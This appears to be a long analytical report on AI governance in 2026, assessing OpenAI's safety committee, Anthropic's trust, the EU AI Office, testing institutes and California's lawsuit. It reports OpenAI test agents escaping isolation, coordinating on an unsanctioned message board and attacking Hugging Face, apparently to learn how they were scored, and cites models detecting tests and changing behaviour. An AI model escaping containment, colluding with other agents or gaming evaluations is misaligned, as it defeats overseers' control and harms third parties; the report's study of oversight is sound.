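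OpenAI's board might have won with better preparation, although the most pessimistic view is that no board in its position could have, because the company could not function without people the board did not control. Nadella improvised his offer of jobs because the dismissal surprised him. Had the directors persuaded him beforehand, or even just reassured him that the staff and the technology would stay put, he might well not have made it. The employees would then have needed to find jobs in small groups, over weeks, while the board had time to explain itself. Fried and Reiter criticize the structure for a different reason, that directors who answer to nobody may do too much as easily as too little, but they also think few companies will choose it again.

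On balance, the structure made it possible for employees and Microsoft to reverse the dismissal, and the board's handling of it gave them strong reasons to try. Even a better-prepared board would have had perhaps an even chance, at best, of making the dismissal last.

### Three other boards that dismissed a leader

Other boards have tried to remove a popular leader, in organisations very different from an AI company.

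In June 2012 the board of the University of Virginia announced the resignation of its president, Teresa Sullivan, after less than two years. The board's head, Helen Dragas, had gathered members' support one by one instead of holding a vote at a meeting, and cited a philosophical difference. Professors, students and donors protested. The governor then warned that he would ask the whole board to resign if it did not settle the matter, and the board voted unanimously to reinstate Sullivan.

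Market Basket is a family-owned supermarket chain in New England. In June 2014 directors aligned with one side of the family dismissed the chief executive, Arthur T. Demoulas, who came from the other side. Warehouse workers and drivers stopped deliveries, customers stayed away, and the shelves emptied. In late August the rival relatives agreed to sell their majority stake to his side for about $1.5 billion, and he came back.

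American Apparel, a clothing company, suspended its founder, Dov Charney, that same June over alleged misconduct. Charney borrowed from a hedge fund, Standard General, to raise his stake to about 43 percent. But the fund and the board agreed that his return would depend on an investigation, and the company dismissed him in December.

| Board | Reason it gave | What staff did | Who else mattered | Result |
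|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Lack of candour, without examples | Threatened to join Microsoft | Microsoft and investors | Leader back in five days |
| University of Virginia, 2012 | A philosophical difference | Protested publicly | The governor and donors | Leader back in 16 days |
| Market Basket, 2014 | Little beyond a wish for new leadership | Stopped deliveries | Customers | Leader back after nine weeks, with his side of the family buying out the other |
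| American Apparel, 2014 | Alleged misconduct, with an investigation | No mass walkout | A hedge fund that had lent him money | Leader never reinstated |

Three cases chosen because their outcomes are well known can disprove a general claim, but they can't show how often boards lose or which cause matters most. Virginia's professors owned no shares in the university, so staff don't need to be superstakeholders to help reverse a dismissal. Market Basket's workers had no offer like the one Microsoft made to OpenAI's staff, and they won by stopping work instead of leaving. In both cases the final decision depended on people with legal power. Virginia's governor could put pressure on the board's members, and Market Basket's owners could sell their shares.

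American Apparel's board gave specific reasons for dismissing its founder and started an investigation, which OpenAI's board did not. This may have helped it succeed. But the company had also been losing money for years, which made its founder easier to dismiss, and no rich partner offered to hire everyone who wanted to leave with him.

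## Judging the safety bodies inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body that can restrain the business for the sake of safety. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a group of directors who can stop the company from releasing an AI model. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of outsiders who choose most of the company's directors. Neither body seems to have had a public fight like the one OpenAI's directors lost in 2023, so anyone assessing them has to rely on documents and a few smaller incidents.

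### How two attorneys general kept OpenAI's nonprofit in control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The company wanted to sell ordinary shares to investors, which its old structure made difficult. State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States, and two of them could have challenged the plan in court: Kathy Jennings in Delaware, whose law governs OpenAI's corporate structure, and Rob Bonta in California, where the company has its headquarters. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in charge. Jennings and Bonta accepted a revised plan on October 28, 2025, in return for a list of commitments.

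The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of it, and Microsoft about 27 percent. The commitments give the Foundation far more control than a 26 percent stake normally would.

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
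- On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. It can demand safety measures, up to halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
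- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not be a member of that board. Within a year, at least one other Foundation director also had to be off it.
- OpenAI must warn Delaware's attorney general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

Most overseers would be glad to have these powers. The commitments also give two outside officials grounds to step in if OpenAI breaks them. The directors of Ben & Jerry's had impressive promises too, but a judge found that they could not sue on the company's behalf to enforce them.

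Directors must ignore profit on "safety and security issues", but the wording leaves room for dispute about which issues those are. Delaying a launch by a month to run more tests is both a safety decision and a very expensive commercial one, much as the Israeli ice cream licence was both an operational matter and a brand matter.

The committee also has to act to stop a release. The commitments don't require its approval before a model goes on the market, whereas the law requires approval before a new drug can be sold. If the committee is busy, divided or poorly informed, the release goes ahead.

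The Foundation and the company also share directors and financial interests. At first every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the people who might have to remove that board were mostly its own members. The Foundation's wealth consists largely of its stake in the company, worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. A halt that cut the company's value by a tenth would have cost the Foundation about $13 billion. The duty to consider only the mission should keep directors from giving that loss any weight, but they would still be aware of it.

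### The committee's record and the July 2026 attack

There seems to be no public record of the committee halting or delaying a release. But in July 2025, before the commitments existed, Altman postponed a model with downloadable weights to run more safety tests. His announcement did not mention the committee, and outsiders cannot tell whether it had asked for the delay.

The most serious known incident since then began in a cybersecurity test, not a release. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR, which investigated with OpenAI's cooperation, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

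A right to stop releases is not much use against models that do damage during testing. The committee's remit also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded better isolation beforehand. It is not publicly known whether it ever asked about isolation. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and on September 12 Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. California still sued the company in November over the attack.

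In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shut down its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the attack. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain those risks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report and a day later added the company's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." OpenAI said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Constantin admitted she should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

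Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so they disagree partly about whether to call this a team. It matters more to the committee whether anyone can still tell it about all the risks. Constantin thought no single team could. OpenAI's answer, that everyone reports to Jain, partly addresses this concern because one person should know about every risk. But if the committee hears about them all through one executive, it also depends heavily on that executive.

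### Paul Christiano joins the committee

Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. He can judge technical evidence for himself, having led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and later founded the research group that METR grew out of. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he would serve on the Safety and Security Committee and that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

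He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, but warned that the numbers are subjective and do not come from a precise model. A steady 4 percent a year would total only about 11.5 percent over three years, so he evidently expects the annual risk to grow.

Overseers often lack urgency, but a committee member who thinks there is a 4 percent chance of catastrophe within twelve months can at least argue that waiting is dangerous. OpenAI can't easily dismiss him as an alarmist. Christiano points out that the company itself has predicted it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and that many of its researchers and leaders share his concern about rapid self-improvement. He cites a post on the subject by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

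His appointment also came about seven weeks before the deadline for having a second Foundation director who was not on the company's board. If he stays off that board, he may satisfy that condition. The appointment would still be more than a formality, since OpenAI could have chosen somebody much less worried.

Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can still verify very little about the committee's behavior or results. He can help the committee understand the evidence better, but OpenAI still produces most of it.

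### Three dismissals and a letter to the committee

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

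Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies.

- Korbak said he had tried to follow the rules for dealing with outsiders as they then stood, while OpenAI was still writing its policies for an unprecedented investigation.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable to human monitors. He said he had coordinated this with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
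- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

All three denied leaking a story about less readable AI designs to The Information, a technology news site. They also wrote that nobody had asked them about a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo.

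OpenAI's reply came from the company, not the committee. The company wrote that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The Associated Press quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

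The two accounts differ most on whether the policies were clear, and outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI has not published the policies or the findings. A company that tests dangerous systems needs to enforce confidentiality, even against well-meaning staff. The letter comes from people defending their reputations, and they concede that Wang opened an email she should not have seen. But if the rules were changing from week to week, as Korbak and colleagues maintain, dismissing people for breaking them is harder to justify.

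The dismissals could affect the committee regardless of who is right about them. An overseer needs to hear from engineers who can answer without risking their jobs, as the Boeing case showed, and Balesni says he had been discussing his work directly with board members. Colleagues who believe he lost his job over such contact will probably be more careful about whom they talk to. The letter asks OpenAI to specify how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which seems reasonable whatever the truth about the dismissals. It also urges the company not to use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR.

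The staff may also be more useful to the committee than they were to the board in 2023. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition for government help in deliberately slowing automated AI development. Signing a petition is easier than giving up a share sale, so the committee should not count on all 394, but it would have some allies inside the company if it halted a release.

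### Anthropic's trust and its five classes of shares

Anthropic's trust has no direct right to stop a release and works through the board instead. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* describes a special class of stock that lets the trustees elect and remove a growing number of directors, reaching a majority within four years. The company designed the arrangement to keep trustees from having any financial interest in Anthropic. Like OpenAI's business, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation.

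Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, in the biggest stock market listing ever, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of October 26, set out five classes of shares, but Anthropic could still amend these terms before the listing.

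| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but no more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose | None |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
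| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The founders therefore have far more votes than their share of the company would give them. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion. Each founder would then own about 1.4 percent of the company, and the seven together about a tenth, though they cast just over half the votes.

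If most of the founders can't agree, their special share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. It lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, the board will split into three groups serving three-year terms after the founders' share lapses, which would slow a hostile takeover.

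The founders' 50.1 percent does not let them choose the trust's directors, so buying Class A shares would not help an investor who wanted a less cautious company. In this respect the structure protects the trust rather well from shareholders, but it gives much less protection against the founders, who run the company, know far more about it than any trustee and have the confidence of many employees.

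### How much the trust's majority is worth

In the weeks before the listing, the trust did not have the board majority it was entitled to. In the post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer Loops (2026) worked out from the charter who had chosen each director. The trust was entitled to four of the seven seats, but one had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May. Its three directors were Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. The other three were Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, and Yasmin Razavi, the investors' representative. If the board split three to three, the chief executive would normally have the deciding vote.

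For about five months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the Amodeis and Razavi. Directors don't necessarily vote with whoever appointed them, and nothing suggests the board ever split this way. But the trust could have filled the seat on its own, and an overseer worried about a coming conflict would surely have done so sooner.

The trustees also have little experience in AI safety research. In late October they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former central banker; and Christopher Stubbs, an astrophysicist. A fifth seat was vacant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought they looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Governance experience may be enough for choosing directors, but trustees who can't judge a technical dispute will find it hard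 to tell whether their directors are handling it well.

The vacancy among the trustees arose in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). There is no sign that Cuéllar was lenient in the hope of a job, but his move shows that a trustee can go straight from overseeing Anthropic to working for it. Research on capture gives good reasons to worry about that, and many regulators make their officials wait before joining a company they have overseen.

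Accounts of the trust's powers differ. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a trust that can block important decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both descriptions could be right if the trust blocks decisions through its directors. Loops found that Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and presumed this was meant to give the trust's directors time to object.

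Oddly, the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official.

### Who can overrule the trust

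Anthropic's employees could decide a conflict between the founders and the trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported in September that employees would get shares with tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. Under one rule, the appointment or removal of one director can go to an employee vote. If that director is one of the trust's four on a board of seven, the vote would decide whether the trust keeps its majority. Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

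OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023 and won by threatening to leave. Anthropic has turned some of that informal power into a legal right to vote. A vote is more orderly than a mass resignation, and the staff could use it to defend the trust's choice of director as well as to defeat it. But Anthropic's employees are superstakeholders, as OpenAI's were in 2023. An employee whose shares would fall in value if the board delayed a model has a reason to vote against a director who wants the delay.

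Stockholders may have another way to end the trust's power. When Anthropic introduced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The company called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct mistakes. Loops found no such provision in the charter in force in early October 2026. That charter let stockholders convert the trust's share into an ordinary one only if the trust agreed. Loops presumed that the supermajority rule was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

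It is unclear whether the rule survived the listing. If it did, its effect would depend on how it counts votes. Suppose, for illustration, that it required two thirds of all votes, including those from the founders' special share. The founders could then block any attempt to end the trust, because everyone else has only 49.9 percent. To end it themselves, they would need another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of the Class A votes. With a hypothetical 85 percent threshold, they would need about 70 percent of the Class A votes.

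In early October, a voting agreement to which the trust appeared to be a party was also secret. Loops pointed out that it might require the trust to appoint directors in a certain way. Until outsiders can read the current versions of both agreements, they cannot complete even the first check, on the trust's legal powers.

The trust also oversees a company that depends on other companies. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand but has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and supply it with computing. They have no ordinary votes, but Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal either. In Mowshowitz's reading, the prospectus also claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, and rules out slowing down alone. Directors who wanted Anthropic to slow down alone would be challenging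 its business plan.

### Scores for the companies' safety frameworks

Both companies publish safety frameworks, which explain what dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from risk management in older safety-critical industries, covering four areas including governance. Total scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 52 percent.

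Almost none of the companies had specified which abilities would make them pause development, or quantified the risk they would tolerate. This weakens an overseer's position. OpenAI's committee can halt a release that the company's thresholds allow, but it would have to persuade everyone without a written standard to point to. By contrast, a dam inspector who orders a reservoir lowered can say that she set the same limit at other cracked dams.

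These scores measure what companies have written down, so a weak overseer can still score well. OpenAI's board would have looked strong on paper in November 2023.

### Both bodies compared

The table below applies the checks to both bodies, with a final row for whether anyone has tested their powers.

| Check | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
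| Legal powers | Can halt a release; attorneys general watch over the arrangement | Elects and removes most directors; no direct power over releases; the rules for ending its power are unclear |
| Dependence | The Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI shares; the company needs its staff and computing suppliers | Trustees have no financial stake; the company needs its founders, staff and computing suppliers |
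| Own evidence | Has an expert member, but OpenAI supplies most of the facts; METR is a partial check | Relies on Anthropic and the directors; trustees have little AI safety expertise |
| Time | Must act before a launch; how much notice it gets is not public | Replacing directors is slow; one seat stayed empty for months |
| Acceptance | Some staff favour slowing down, but the dismissals may have frightened others | The founders designed the trust, but have not had to accept a costly decision from it in public |
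| Tested use | No publicly recorded halt | Has appointed directors; no public dispute with the founders |

On paper, OpenAI's committee has the more useful power in an emergency, because it can block a particular model. Anthropic's trust would have to persuade or replace its directors, who would then have to win a board vote. The trust is better protected against financial incentives, since its trustees gain nothing when the share price rises. Whether either body would win a serious conflict probably depends more on the staff, the founders and the suppliers than on these differences.

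Little is publicly known about how either body behaves. OpenAI's models attacked another company while the committee was responsible for overseeing safety. OpenAI dismissed three people who had worked closely with outsiders on safety, and the committee gained a member who thinks the industry is failing. Anthropic's trust let its majority lapse for months, and a trustee left to join management.

Everything else is inference from a lack of public conflict, which could have very different explanations. OpenAI's committee may have quietly made the company fix several models before launch, or it may have approved whatever it received. The trust's directors may agree with the Amodeis because Anthropic is being careful, or because they hear mostly from the Amodeis. The July attack is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI's committee had been demanding in private, though a demanding committee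 could also have missed the problem.

Christiano's conduct may become the best evidence available about the committee. He estimates a 15 percent risk of catastrophe within three years, so he is unlikely to stay for long on a committee that approves everything, and doing so could damage his reputation. His staying would be only mild evidence that the committee works, since he might hope to improve it from inside. Outsiders would learn much more if he resigned and published his reasons.

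## Judging public AI regulators, testing institutes and standards bodies

If an AI company refuses to hand over information about a dangerous model, the European Commission can fine it and California's attorney general can subpoena it. The American and British institutes that test models for their governments can only ask for the information. The table shows what each public body and the two organisations that write Europe's technical standards could do in December 2026.

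| Body | Basis | Compel information or access | Stop a release | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | The EU's AI Act | Yes | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but companies need no approval beforehand | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's attorney general | State law | Can subpoena information | Only by persuading a court | Through a court, up to $1 million per violation of the 2025 AI law |
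| US testing center | Voluntary agreements | No | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Voluntary agreements | No | No | No |
| CEN and CENELEC | A request from the European Commission | No | No | No |

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies that make these models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. On that day, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), the office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models and require access to them, order companies to fix problems, and impose fines. It can evaluate models before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

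These are strong powers, but a company may release a model without waiting for permission. If the office is too busy to act, the release goes ahead, just as it does if OpenAI's safety committee fails to step in. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36 people, who have to cover every major developer in the world.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to companies on August 24, with extra questions for makers of the riskiest models. The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers and appointed a scientific adviser to support its testing. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, found the office very cooperative before August and thinks it now expects companies to be ready.

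OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, days before the new powers began. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the attack from "a company blog post". On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told AI companies to sort out their own problems and warned that "in extreme cases" the Commission could recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

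A recall might not have helped in July, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI described the models in the attack as experimental. The scope of the exemption is debatable, especially if a company tests a new model alongside one it already sells. An assessor should still treat testing as a probable gap in the office's powers.

The AI Office also has no board of its own to protect it. It is part of the Commission, whose leaders control its staff and budget and want Europe to attract more AI investment. A recall would anger the European businesses that had built products on the model, and they would probably complain to those leaders. No fine or recall seems to have followed by early December, so nobody knows how the Commission would respond.

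### How Europe postponed its rules for high-risk systems

The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety feature in a machine. National authorities handle most of the enforcement. The rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026 for most of these systems and a year later for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

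In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused. In September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's economy, also called for a pause in the high-risk rules. Two months later the Commission proposed one in a package called the Digital Omnibus.

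The European Parliament approved the changes in June 2026. Its press release, *AI Act* (2026), says they should help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. The Council, which represents national governments, approved them on June 29 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), five weeks before the first high-risk rules were due to start.

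The deadline for most high-risk systems is now December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than before, and the deadline for those built into regulated products is August 2, 2028, twelve months later. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* explains that the law also simplified the duties of smaller organisations and banned AI systems for making sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The law kept the AI Office's new powers over general-purpose models.

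Companies asked for a delay and got much of what they wanted, after the Commission had refused. But they could also point to a real problem, because the technical standards that would have set out how to comply did not exist.

### Late standards and the people who write them

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations that bring together Europe's national standards bodies. Once the EU has published one of their "harmonised" standards in its official journal, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. Companies may comply another way, but then they have to show that their method is good enough.

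The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) shows how late the standards were. The Commission requested them in May 2023, two years after proposing the law, and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline, and then missed the Commission's extended deadline of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still unfinished. The Digital Omnibus cites the missing standards as one reason for the delay.

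CEN and CENELEC have no authority to postpone a law, but their late standards helped postpone this one. They didn't have to threaten anyone, because the Commission depended on them in the sense Emerson described: it needed standards that nobody else could supply in time. The Commission first proposed to start the high-risk rules once the standards were ready, with the new dates only as a backstop. Lawmakers wisely chose fixed dates instead, because the original plan would have let the committee's pace decide when the rules took effect.

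A joint committee called JTC 21 does the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in January 2025 that just over half of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. It argued that companies were writing their own rules. The count is useful, but the group has a strong view on the matter, and consultants may work for clients other than companies.

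There is a more innocent explanation for the numbers. Drafting a standard takes years of meetings, mostly unpaid by the committee, and a large company can spare an engineer more easily than a charity can. Companies also employ many of the people who know how AI systems work. But whatever the reason, the effect may be much the same, because members who want a vague or late standard can get one by raising one more reasonable objection. There is no good evidence that anyone on JTC 21 did this on purpose, though it would be very hard to tell from ordinary disagreement.

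In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to publish standards faster by giving the late drafts to small groups of experts and allowing publication without the usual second vote. This made delay harder but gave those experts more influence. An assessor would want their names and employers before relying on the standards.

The standards matter less for the most powerful models. The Commission had not asked for any standards on general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament, and pointed companies to a voluntary code of practice instead. Following the code is a practical way to show compliance, but it does not bring the legal presumption of compliance that following the standards does.

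### The American and British testing institutes

The American institute has had three names in about three years. It began under President Biden as the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

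The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has no legal right to see any model. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to testing in August 2024, and the center later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reports. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

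Government testers can get very good access. The government may test models before and after release, and companies may supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Testers who only have the public version may learn more about its refusals than about what the model can do. But the companies decide whether to give this access. Any of them could credibly threaten to leave, since it would lose some goodwill in Washington but face no fine. Having five companies in the scheme helps a little, because one that left would stand out.

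The center depends even more heavily on politicians. In May it had a newly appointed director, Chris Fall. Six months later it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News reported that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center could never block a model, but it could tell the public what it had found. It has apparently stopped doing so, and the reason is not public. If somebody ordered it to stop, they overrode almost the only power it had.

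In August 2026, the White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing AI models' hacking abilities, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). The text was still secret in September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Although some details of hacking tests ought to be secret, a company that passes a secret test can't use it to reassure anybody, and a tester whose advice is ignored has no published standard to point to.

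Britain's institute has a similar legal position and a better reputation for publishing. The government created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, without a statute, and placed it inside the department for science and technology. In February 2025 the minister in charge, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and refocused it on dangers such as cyberattacks, chemical weapons and crime, leaving out bias and freedom of speech. The technical staff continued much of their earlier work, but a minister can still change the institute's purpose with an announcement.

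Even complete access might not be enough. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect testing and change their behaviour, and that seeing their internal workings does not fully solve this. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, an institute may put great effort into investigating and still have a low probability of learning the truth. Rost's ratings of six oversight arrangements are one person's judgement, as the paper says, but the point about testing does not depend on them.

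Rost also borrows a definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens that is useful for judging the institutes. Under it, someone must be able to see what the company does, make it explain itself, and impose consequences. The institutes see some of what companies do and perhaps get them to explain a little of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they choose. "Entirely" seems too strong because governments also run tests, though the public can check very little of that testing.

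### What California dropped between 2024 and 2025

California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI bill much stronger than the state's current law. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, a narrower law from the same senator, Scott Wiener.

| Subject | Vetoed bill of 2024 | Law of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
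| Release | Forbidden if the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published report on the model |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report to the attorney general within 72 hours | Report to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
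| Largest penalties | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

The largest penalty for a model that used $200 million of computing would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The 2025 law's $1 million penalty is little money to such a company. But that law protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

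OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the 2024 bill, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The opponents had won a concession even before the veto, when legislators removed a plan for a new state agency to oversee the most powerful models. Even the strongest version of the bill would not have required companies to get official approval before releasing a model.

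Newsom wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it selected models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. A small model in a hospital might be more dangerous than a big one that writes poems. This is a reasonable objection to the bill's threshold, though the 2025 law he signed also applies only to models trained with a huge amount of computing. The objection supports adding rules for small models more than it supports dropping the audits of large ones.

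### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the Hugging Face attack and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September 2026. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says the office was also watching whether other AI companies obeyed state law. The office sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation on November 16.

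The lawsuit relies on two older kinds of law, unfair competition and public nuisance, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance, such as a polluted river or a blocked road, interferes with rights a whole community shares. The 2025 law may not have been much use. It makes companies report a loss of control over a model if somebody dies or is injured, and nobody was hurt in the attack. It also covers models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely, but that would be harder to prove.

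The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, after disclosing only 27 incidents. If that is right, the public heard about at most a third of them. OpenAI might say the others were trivial, and the two totals may cover different kinds of incidents.

The attorney general also had trouble getting evidence. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the complaint that OpenAI had answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. A subpoena is much better than a voluntary agreement, but a company with good lawyers can delay its response. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI told the Associated Press the lawsuit singles it out for a problem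 every major AI lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

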